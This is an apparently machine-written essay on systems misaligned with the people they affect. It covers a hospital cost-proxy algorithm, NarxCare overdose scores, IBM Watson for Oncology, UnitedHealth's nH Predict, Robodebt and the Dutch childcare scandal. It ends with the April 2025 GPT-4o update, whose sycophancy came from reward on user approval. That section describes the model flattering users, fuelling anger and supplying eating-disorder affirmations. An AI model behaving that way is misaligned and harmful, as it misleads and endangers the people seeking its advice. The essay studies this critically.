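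*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) stresses that the findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The developer's own data partly resolve that concern for this product, though it remains fair for others. After the researchers contacted it, the developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The actuarial firm Milliman later tested two of its own models, built for Medicare, against the same definition of bias and reported no sign of it (Milliman, 2020). The firm had an obvious interest in that result, but not every product necessarily shares the fault.

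The developer and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the patients, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. The improvement required no new statistical technique, which is unusually strong evidence that the original objective was wrong.

It is less clear whether hospitals stopped relying on the old scores. The improvements succeeded in a test, but the researchers described putting them into a future version as a goal. In October 2019 New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate, or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product.

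Such faults have since become easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method, AEquity, that identified the bias in the cost target from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A hospital could run a check of that size before switching a system on. Researchers still often skip checks for bias. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026), a review, cites a finding that only 5 of 84 studies of decision-support software for surgery reported any analysis of fairness between groups.

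### Whether doctors chose better

Doctors helped decide who joined the care management programme, so its data allow a rough test of the British paper's claim that harmful systems are often at least as effective as people.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the people who enrolled were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%. The doctors thus tended to go along with the scores and corrected very little of the bias, and the difference could be due to chance.

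The enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of its active chronic conditions. The researchers calculated the share of conditions that would have been covered if software had filled the same number of places. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs would have covered 4.7%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have covered 7.6%. By this measure, even a model with the wrong target would have selected sicker patients than the hospital did, and a model with a better target would have covered more than twice as much illness as the hospital did.

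The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors. Enrolment also depended on a patient's clinic, insurance history and other administrative factors, and a doctor may know that a very ill patient has little to gain from more phone calls from a nurse. The researchers also used their own models, not the commercial tool, for these last two calculations. Still, a hospital that went back to choosing patients by judgement alone might have helped fewer of the sickest people. A misaligned system can be better than the process it replaced and still much worse than the same system with a different target, so a deployer may reasonably keep it but has a strong reason to fix it.

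### NarxCare's overdose risk scores

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, made by the company Bamboo Health, turns a patient's entries into scores. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes three "Narx Scores", for opioids (which the company calls narcotics), sedatives and stimulants, that compare a patient's exposure to each type of drug with other people's in the database. A separate Overdose Risk Score estimates the likelihood of an accidental fatal overdose. All four scores run from 000 to 999, so they are easy to confuse.

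A Narx Score starts from percentile ranks. In the company's worked example, a patient's average rank is 84 for opioid dose, 57 for overlapping prescriptions, 77 for the number of prescribers, 61 for the number of pharmacies and 0 for sedative dose. Opioid dose counts three times, overlaps count twice and the rest count once:

(3 × 84 + 2 × 57 + 77 + 61 + 0) ÷ 8 = 63

The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the software puts a 2 at the end of the score, making it 632. Only about 1% of patients score 600 or more.

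Patients in very different situations can have the same score. The company gives the example of a man with mild back pain, a score of 671 and 17 prescribers in a year. He might be collecting drugs from one doctor after another, but the company says he might also attend a clinic with many staff, or have such poor access to care that he depends on emergency departments. In another example, a woman who has never received an opioid has an opioid score of 30, because she takes sedatives and the company wants to warn doctors against combining them with opioids.

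The Overdose Risk Score comes from logistic regression, a standard method that weighs several inputs to estimate a probability. Bamboo Health trained it on data from more than 5,000 people who died of overdoses in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, and from 500,000 patients who had not died of an overdose. All nine inputs come from the prescription database. The total opioid dose over the past year has the most weight, about 25% to 30%, followed by the number of pharmacies the patient has used. Other inputs cover longer-term doses, sedatives and the number of prescribers. The formula leaves out mental illness, previous overdoses and street drugs because the database does not record them.

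Medicines for treating opioid addiction count toward a patient's overdose risk score. One of these, buprenorphine, can count as a high dose, so a patient who starts treatment may get a higher score. Bamboo Health tells clinicians to watch for this. Stopping the medicine would eventually lower the score, but it would also remove a protection against overdose. This is a reason to be careful with advice like Cleveland Clinic's headline *Optimize patients for surgery by reducing their overdose risk score*.

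### From a score to a refusal

Any authorised prescriber or pharmacist can see Narx Scores on a website or in their patient-record software. Many health systems show the scores at the top of a patient's record or beside vital signs such as blood pressure. Bamboo Health encourages staff to look at them early in a visit, so a doctor may see them before hearing why the patient has come.

NarxCare does not refuse anyone treatment. On paper, the doctor or pharmacist makes the whole decision. The company warns repeatedly that its information should never be the "sole justification for providing or refusing to provide medications", and says the software is meant to aid medical decisions, not replace them. It also says the overdose score is not for use by the police.

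In practice, some patients find that their score determines their treatment. Anson's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* describes how patients with high scores may not get opioids, or may lose their doctor because they are "too risky". UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* tells of a patient named Adams whose doctor said he could not prescribe pain medicine because NarxCare had identified her as at high risk of an overdose. If the doctor had no other reason, he went against the company's instruction to clinicians not to base such decisions on the score alone.

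It is hard to say how many refusals the scores cause. American doctors were already prescribing fewer opioids, and people disagree about why. Andrew Kolodny, a critic of opioid prescribing, told UNC Media Hub that the profession was recognising a terrible mistake, and rejected the explanation that doctors feared the Drug Enforcement Administration. A doctor who has already decided to refuse may use the score as a convenient reason. Individual patients' accounts show that some doctors delegate the decision to the score, but not how often this happens.

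### What validation found

Bamboo Health sold NarxCare before anyone had published an independent test of it. The company's *External Validation of NarxCare as Useful Clinical Decision Support Tool* acknowledges that the first published external validation of the score was a study in *Drug and Alcohol Dependence*. Critics quoted by Drug War Facts object that such tools entered clinical care without rigorous outside testing, public data or regulatory approval.

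The publicly funded study found the software effective as an "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener", according to Bamboo Health's *Peer Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution*. But it examined the Narx Score for opioids as a sign of drug misuse and addiction, whereas the Overdose Risk Score is supposed to predict deaths. A screening test is also meant to pick out people for further questions, so a good result does not justify refusing them medicine.

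Bamboo Health, the company behind the overdose score, tested the formula on data from a second state, covering 2017 to 2023, with about 400 people who had died of an overdose and 32,000 who had not. Specificity, the share of survivors whom the formula correctly classed as lower risk, was 81% on the original data but only 41% on the new data. The formula therefore classed 59% of the survivors in the new data as higher risk, almost the same as the 63% of those who died.

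The company's breakdown by score is slightly more favorable to the formula. People who scored 600 or more had 4.4 times the odds of death of those who scored below 200, compared with 19 to 29 times in the original data. Even at the top of the scale, the new data contained about 13 deaths and 300 survivors. More than half of the people who died, 210 of the 400, had scored below 200, so a doctor who was reassured by a low score would have been wrong about most of the people who needed help.

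The company reports a precision of 52% on the new data, which could easily mislead a clinician into thinking that half the patients classed as higher risk went on to die. That figure fits a calculation that treats deaths and survivors as equally common. With 400 deaths and 32,000 survivors, the same error rates give a precision of about 1%.

Bamboo Health notes that the second sample was much smaller, and it has a convincing explanation for the decline. The formula was based on data from an epidemic of prescription drugs, but by the time of the second sample, illegal opioids, which do not appear in prescription records, had become a much larger cause of death. Addiction medicines had also become more common among the people who died, rising from 7% in the first dataset to 23% in the second.

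This makes the overdose score mainly a functional failure. Its target, accidental overdose death, is what patients, doctors and the public want to prevent, but the formula became bad at predicting it. The Narx Scores are harder to classify. They measure exposure to drugs, and a pharmacist who reads a high score as a sign of addiction is using a poor proxy. The pharmacist's interests may also differ from the patient's, since an overdose after a prescription can end a career, while leaving a patient in pain rarely does.

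Bamboo Health did not withdraw the overdose score when it published results showing a decline in accuracy. By September 2023 the company had a second version, with different inputs and weights, that it said performed better, and it encouraged users to ask about switching. The original remained the generally available version.

Epic, which makes software for patient records, built a competitor to NarxCare that scores patients' risk of opioid abuse and overdose. *External validation of Epic's risk of opioid abuse and overdose model* tested the score on records from 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems. Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports that the score was poor at predicting individual patients' outcomes. Nicole Fitzgerald, a researcher at Columbia University, was alarmed that this was the first real test of a model already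 in use, and told Filter that commercial health systems should demand much more evidence before they deploy one.

### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two human champions on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM then promised to apply it to medicine. Doctors entered a cancer patient's details into Watson for Oncology, and the software recommended treatments. The doctor still chose the treatment, so little authority was formally handed over.

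From 2012, IBM trained the system with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The specialists ranked the relevant features of patients' histories, such as the location of a tumour, and ranked studies of each therapy. They then checked the software's answers to test cases, and engineers tuned it until its answers matched the specialists', according to a news report reposted by Low (2018). The hospital did not use the software for its own patients.

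Watson was therefore trained, in effect, to agree with a group of specialists at one hospital. That is a sensible proxy for good treatment if the specialists are right and patients elsewhere resemble theirs. Buyers might have expected something different, because IBM promoted Watson for its ability to digest medical research. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that the recommendations came only from training by human overseers, not from Watson's own analysis of data. IBM's executives replied that the product was at an early stage and improving fast, and that it saved doctors time.

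In July 2018, Watson was in the news for giving potentially dangerous treatment advice. Futurism notes that the advice was based on hypothetical patients, so there is no evidence here that anyone received the wrong drug. The advice is still evidence that the software could fail badly, and it was a good reason to keep Watson away from real patients until it was fixed. Strickland reported in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (2019) that no study had yet shown a benefit to patients.

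Strickland's article also describes how software of that period struggled with medical text. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told her that such systems could not understand ambiguity or notice the subtle clues that a human doctor would. He was judging the language technology of 2019, which predates today's models. On this evidence, Watson's problems were mostly functional failure and inflated claims, both of which are in Raji and colleagues' taxonomy. Giving the software a different objective would not have enabled it to understand medical text.

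Watson eventually lost its authority. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had already dropped a separate Watson project after spending $62 million, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. A decade after IBM moved into healthcare, Watson was for sale, MedCity News reports. Customers and investors had seen too little for their money. Ordinary commercial pressure worked better as a correction here than it did for NarxCare, perhaps because a hospital can tell when an expensive product is not useful. A clinic has much more trouble noticing that it wrongly refused a patient, since that patient has gone elsewhere.

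### What the British paper's two articles support

The UK government cited Strickland for the claim that medical algorithms had misdiagnosed American patients. But Watson for Oncology advised on treatment for people already diagnosed with cancer, and poor treatment advice, though a serious fault, is different from misdiagnosis. The diagnosing in Strickland's article was a 2014 demonstration, described in the opening passage that Language Log's *Ouch* quotes.

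The paper cited the journalist Maia Szalavitz's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) for incorrect prescriptions, but the harm described in that title is a refusal to treat. NarxCare produces numbers, not recommendations for a drug or dose, and doctors and pharmacists may respond to those numbers by withholding a prescription. "Incorrect prescriptions" would better describe Watson's bad advice.

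Watson is also a poor example of people handing more control to a harmful system, because hospitals gave it little control and some took that control back. NarxCare is a better example, because its scores stayed on clinicians' screens after the company's own data showed how much the scores' accuracy had fallen.

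## Software that cuts off care and benefits

A doctor can disregard a NarxCare score. Staff have less freedom to disregard software when their employer measures them against its output, and benefit claimants have even less once it has produced a bill. One American insurer and two governments gave software this kind of practical authority over people's entitlements. Each stood to save money when the software's decisions went against those people, so it is not clear that the systems failed the organisations that used them.

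### How nH Predict sets a discharge date

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. About half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage plans, which are run by private insurers. As KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* explains, the government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, however much care that person needs. Every extra day a member spends in a nursing home therefore costs the insurer money.

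People who leave hospital after a stroke or a broken hip often need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy, known as post-acute care. Many insurers pay a company called naviHealth to manage it. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary UnitedHealthcare is the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion in May 2020.

*Finalist*, a collection of Ross and Herman's (2023) investigations for the health news site STAT, describes naviHealth's forecasting tool, nH Predict. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The software finds similar people among 6 million past patients and estimates how much therapy the new patient will need, how long the stay will last and when it should end.

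The tool therefore bases its prediction on how long similar patients stayed, not on how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of cost as a stand-in for medical need, told STAT that patients also leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. The predictions of a model trained on their stays will reflect those limits as well as medical need.

A forecast that is exactly right on average can also lead an insurer to stop paying too early for some patients. Suppose that of ten similar past patients, five went home after 10 days and five after 24. The average is 17 days, although nobody stayed for 17. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, the five slower patients each lose a week of care.

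In June 2019, the nH Predict software estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. She could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer qualified. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

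### Targets that kept staff close to the forecast

Walter's case came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. Former employees told Ross and Herman that after the purchase they had to meet the forecast date, which had previously been a guide. Internal documents support their account. In 2022 the company expected case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the software projected, and in 2023 it reduced the margin to 1%.

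The margin applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the software projected 100 days for ten people, they could stay a total of 101 days. One patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would use up the margin on 700 projected days, or about forty stays of 17 days each, unless other patients left early. A case manager could still ask for that week, but doing so made the target harder to meet.

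Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth replied that it judged staff on many factors. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target used company-wide data and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients' care.

Case managers assembled the records and could approve more days of care but not deny them. They passed other cases to one of the company's doctors, who made the final decision. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that doctors were cutting off care for patients the staff had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company had not known of the complaints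 and that it trained its doctors to read everything.

Several former employees found the forecast useful but blamed the way the company applied it. According to a training document, when a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, case managers were to explain that the projection came from comparable patients around the country and ask why this one should be any different. This wrongly put the burden of proof on the nurse, who could see the patient firsthand.

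UnitedHealth rejects this account of the tool's role. Its lawyers say in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that only doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each person without relying on nH Predict. They say case managers use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue. This is a significant concession, because the software can influence the outcome through those dates even if no doctor looks at its forecast. Someone whose review falls on day 15 can lose coverage that day, while someone with a later review cannot.

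### What the 90% figure measures

In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the insurer decided he could go home while a physiotherapist's notes still recorded weak and paralysed muscles. He stayed in care for another year, until he died, and paid about $150,000.

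The 90% error rate attributed to nH Predict is the share of *challenged* denials that reviewers reversed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* points out. The claim that UnitedHealth knew of a 90% error rate spread further than any other. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* repeats it, along with the lawsuit's estimate that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

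Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, people appeal 200 of them (0.2%), and 180 of those appeals succeed (90%). If the appeals were decided correctly, 180 of the appealed denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has rechecked the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high as an estimate for all denials. But someone may give up because they are too ill to fight or have no relative to make the calls, which is unrelated to whether they needed the care. Calculating an error rate for the software, rather than for denials alone, would also require counting correct approvals and separating the software's forecast from the doctor's decision.

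Better figures exist for a related decision, whether to admit someone to a skilled nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general, covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12% of requests. Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed. The insurers therefore reversed at least 17% of all their denials, a much more useful lower limit than the lawsuit's figures allow.

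NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at insurers that did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its own members' appealed denials, according to a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

These numbers may reflect problems at naviHealth other than nH Predict. UnitedHealth says case managers stopped using the tool for any part of admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspector general's data. If that is true, naviHealth's unusual denial rate, and the reversal of nearly all the denials that were appealed, came from people and procedures without the tool's forecast.

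According to UnitedHealthcare's own figures in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the insurer denied 1.4% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The rate was 12.9% in June 2024, so taking the tool out of admission decisions evidently did not bring denials back down.

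The same Senate report does not establish how much of the rise came from software. UnitedHealthcare was introducing several automated tools at the time, and when it tested one of them, reviewers denied more requests. According to minutes of a company meeting, this was because of evidence against the requests that the original review had missed. The committee's staff found the figures troubling regardless of whether the decisions came from technology or human discretion.

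### Appeals, and a case still waiting for trial

An appeal can reverse a wrong denial, but the patient has to survive the wait and pay for care in the meantime. Medicare's process has five stages. When Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, the software projected a stay of 15 days. Her insurer stopped paying a couple of days after the projected end date, when staff were still moving her with a mechanical hoist. Her daughter recalled making a hundred phone calls, and they lost the first two appeals. Millam went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000, and a judge later ordered the insurer to pay in full.

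Patients who get a denial reversed can soon be denied again. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, had two denials reversed in the summer of 2022, but a third followed within days, and he failed to overturn it. He went home with a fever and returned the next day to hospital, where doctors treated him for bacterial meningitis. Other patients never get a denial reversed. Judith Sullivan could walk only a few feet when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for her nursing home, and a judge still sided with the company.

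In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealthcare because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue their claim for breach of contract, so the remaining issue is whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions.

*Order* (2026), issued in March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions, and how it rewarded the staff who used it. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code. The court put off deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

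Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent everyone affected, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The families' lawyers argue in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their plans, because they would have paid less had they known about nH Predict. No court has yet decided whether the families are right about the tool.

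### When the deployer gets what it wants

nH Predict's objective is an accurate forecast. UnitedHealth's was to reduce expensive nursing home care, and its staff targets joined the two by turning the forecast into a limit. A paper by company executives reported that naviHealth saved more than 20% on each episode of care. Ross and Herman put UnitedHealth's annual savings at several hundred million dollars. On this evidence the system served its deployer well. It was misaligned with patients who recovered slowly, and with Medicare's requirement to assess each person individually.

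The strongest point in the company's favour is that shorter stays can be good for patients. Nursing homes had long kept people longer than necessary because they were paid by the day, and most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower. But to show that the software found the right length of stay, naviHealth would need to compare the outcomes of people who left on the projected date with those of similar people who stayed longer. The company could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study comparing the tool's discharge dates with patients' outcomes.

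The target could also make the forecast look better than it is. If naviHealth's database includes stays that the company ended on the projected date, later forecasts will be based on its own cut-offs. Staff decisions would then match the software's projections more and more closely, even though no one had learned how long patients need to stay.

Documents from CVS, which owns another insurer, Aetna, show the company weighing these objectives more openly. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" of inpatient admissions and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought should be denied. In 2022 CVS also shelved a plan to require fewer advance approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

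Staff at naviHealth warned about nH Predict in 2021, and STAT reported the problem publicly in March 2023. UnitedHealth says naviHealth stopped using the tool for admission requests two months later. Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 require insurers to base decisions on the individual's circumstances and to have a suitable professional review each denial. UnitedHealthcare said that it already complied. Despite the harm its staff had described, naviHealth was still using the tool in February 2026 to plan discharges and help schedule reviews.

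Other insurers face similar complaints. Humana, which also used naviHealth, is defending a lawsuit much like UnitedHealth's. In a separate case, Cigna's members say its software let doctors reject claims in batches at about one per second. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the members asked a court in October 2026 to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people.

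### Robodebt

The central calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple division, and the scheme used no machine learning. The country's welfare agency, Centrelink, paid benefits each fortnight based on what a person had earned in that fortnight, while the tax office's income figures usually covered a whole year. From 2016, Centrelink's software compared the tax office's figures with its own records. If they disagreed and the person did not supply better information, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

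In a simplified example, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200.

| Each fortnight | While working (13 fortnights) | On benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
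| Benefit actually paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | (no claim) | A$200 |
| Apparent overpayment | (no claim) | A$400 |

The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Over 13 fortnights, the software finds a debt of A$5,200.

Averaging a person's yearly income across fortnights gives the right answer only if their income never changes. Otherwise, it tends to make them look overpaid, because people claim benefits when they are earning little, and averaging counts some of the income from their better fortnights in the ones when they claimed.

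Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the records was a reason for an official to investigate, for instance by asking the employer for payslips. The new scheme shifted most of that work to the person under suspicion. Centrelink asked people to explain discrepancies that were sometimes several years old. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter, or whose old employer had closed, could end up with a debt because they hadn't disproved it. Centrelink raised these debts without the evidence of fortnightly income that the law required.

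Whether "misaligned" fits depends on what the government wanted. If it wanted to recover real overpayments, the software did the task badly, because yearly income divided by 26 was a bad proxy for fortnightly income. But the government had also counted on large savings, and false debts bring in money too. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department had warned that averaging income this way was inconsistent with the law. The government used the method anyway, so the software was doing what its deployer chose. It was misaligned with the law and with the people it billed, and the remedy was for officials to obey the law.

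The harm was public by January 2017, when many people were disputing their debts in the press. Members of an appeals tribunal set some of the debts aside that year. The government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method and the scheme continued. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, nearly three years after the outcry and almost five after the lawyers' warning. Later that month, it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt against a woman named Deanna Amato was unlawful.

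By then the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a lawful basis, and had collected about A$751 million of it. It repaid the money and added compensation, so the scheme did not deliver the savings. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, condemned Robodebt in 2023.

After Australia stopped using income averaging, a related fault soon appeared elsewhere in its benefits system. In 2022 parliament changed the law so that officials could choose whether to cancel the payments of jobseekers who missed their obligations, but the software kept cancelling them automatically. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that nearly a thousand people had lost their payments unlawfully.

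### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents towards the cost of childcare and settles the exact amount later. In 2013 it began using a model to give each new application a risk score, and officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory, because nationality made no difference to whether a person had filled in the application correctly. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that officials reviewing high-scoring applications were not told why the software had picked a case. They had to look for errors without knowing what had raised the score, so they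 could not discount the effect of nationality.

A model like this can also produce results that seem to confirm its predictions. Officials who examine one group's applications more closely will find more mistakes in them, even if every group makes mistakes equally often. If those findings are used to train the model again, it can learn to send officials even more applications from that group.

A mistake could ruin a family because the authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole year's benefit if they could not account for part of it, such as a small contribution they owed to the childminder. The debts often ran to tens of thousands of euros. Officials stopped payments and made parents prove they were entitled to them, sometimes without saying which document was missing. The authority denied ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

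The risk model chose some of the people who were then punished under those harsh rules, but the rules did not come from the software. Some of the worst cases began instead when a fraud team suspected a childminding agency and treated hundreds of its customers as suspects. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how many families the model harmed.

The model's objective still differed from the one ministers described in public. They wanted to catch fraudsters, but the model predicted incorrect applications, and its data did not distinguish a parent who misunderstood a complicated form from one who lied. "Misaligned" describes this difference better than it describes Robodebt's averaging. It does not describe the repayment rule, which politicians, officials and, until 2019, the country's highest administrative court all upheld.

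The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of parents in 2017, and that year a lawyer inside the tax authority advised her superiors to compensate some of them. The authority dropped nationality from the model in 2018, but most parents were still waiting for redress. Persistent journalists and members of parliament forced a parliamentary inquiry, which in December 2020 called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The government, which had promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

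Meanwhile, the Dutch agency that pays student grants was using a risk profile of its own to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile relied on age, type of education and distance from the parental home. Although it did not include nationality, it flagged students from migrant families far more often than others. The agency stopped using it in 2023, after journalists had reported the disparity and more than two years after the childcare scandal had brought down the government.

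## Chatbots trained on user approval

nH Predict forecast discharge dates for patients who had not chosen the software, and some of them spent months fighting the results. People choose to ask a chatbot whether to forgive a friend or leave a job, and they decide how far to follow its advice. They often like the answer, and companies use that approval in training. This can lead a chatbot to tell people what they want to hear, although people usually seek advice to get an outside opinion.

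### How approval becomes a training signal

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns such a model into ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine how the finished model behaves.

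People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore often collect a sample of human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. A common version gives each answer a score and assumes that:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she skipped her brother's birthday dinner because he had forgotten her birthday, and asks whether she was right. Answer A congratulates her on setting a boundary. Answer B suggests that he may be hurt too and that she could ring him. If 60% of raters prefer A, the preference model will score it about 0.4 higher than B. If training only raised this score, the chatbot would learn to give answer A every time, even though 40% of raters preferred B. In practice, developers also use other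 reward signals and limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. Whether the raters' slight preference for flattery becomes a fixed habit depends on how developers balance these with the preference score.

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's habit of putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. User approval is a proxy objective, as engagement is for a social media feed. It often works well, since people tend to dislike answers that are useless or obviously wrong. It works worst when the rater cannot check the answer or when the answer judges the rater. The woman's own thumbs-up is less reliable evidence than strangers' votes, and her brother cannot rate the answer.

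### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That April, the company prepared an update meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. The update included better use of memory (what the chatbot retains about a user) and of fresher data, among other changes. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

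Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and nobody outside the company has the data to determine how much of the shift came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The update went through OpenAI's usual review. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared the results with the old one, and the group seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. The launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff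 had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, discouraged it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update because the users who had tried it had responded well. A week later, it described the decision as "the wrong call".

The user test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. These measure much the same approval that the new signal rewarded, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged corrections to its ranking by their effect on MSI. In OpenAI's review, the testers were the most likely to notice a fault that users enjoyed, but the company preferred its metrics to their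 judgement. In its defence, the testers' complaint was vague, and a developer that held back every update that felt slightly wrong to someone would release very little.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI said the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report about someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger mental health but gave no count of people harmed, so it is unknown how much harm was done in those few days.

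By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The update was misaligned by a fairly strict standard, because OpenAI had stated in writing that it did not want this behaviour. The model was capable of better, since the previous version had given more balanced answers. But the faulty version was in general use for only about four days, whereas Robodebt continued for years after the public outcry. OpenAI could restore a working earlier version within a day, and the people complaining were its own customers.

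OpenAI also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and began adding sycophancy tests to its launch reviews. It planned an early trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. The company admitted that it had not focused on the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had grown a great deal within a year. It kept training on user feedback but said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

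### How often models take the user's side

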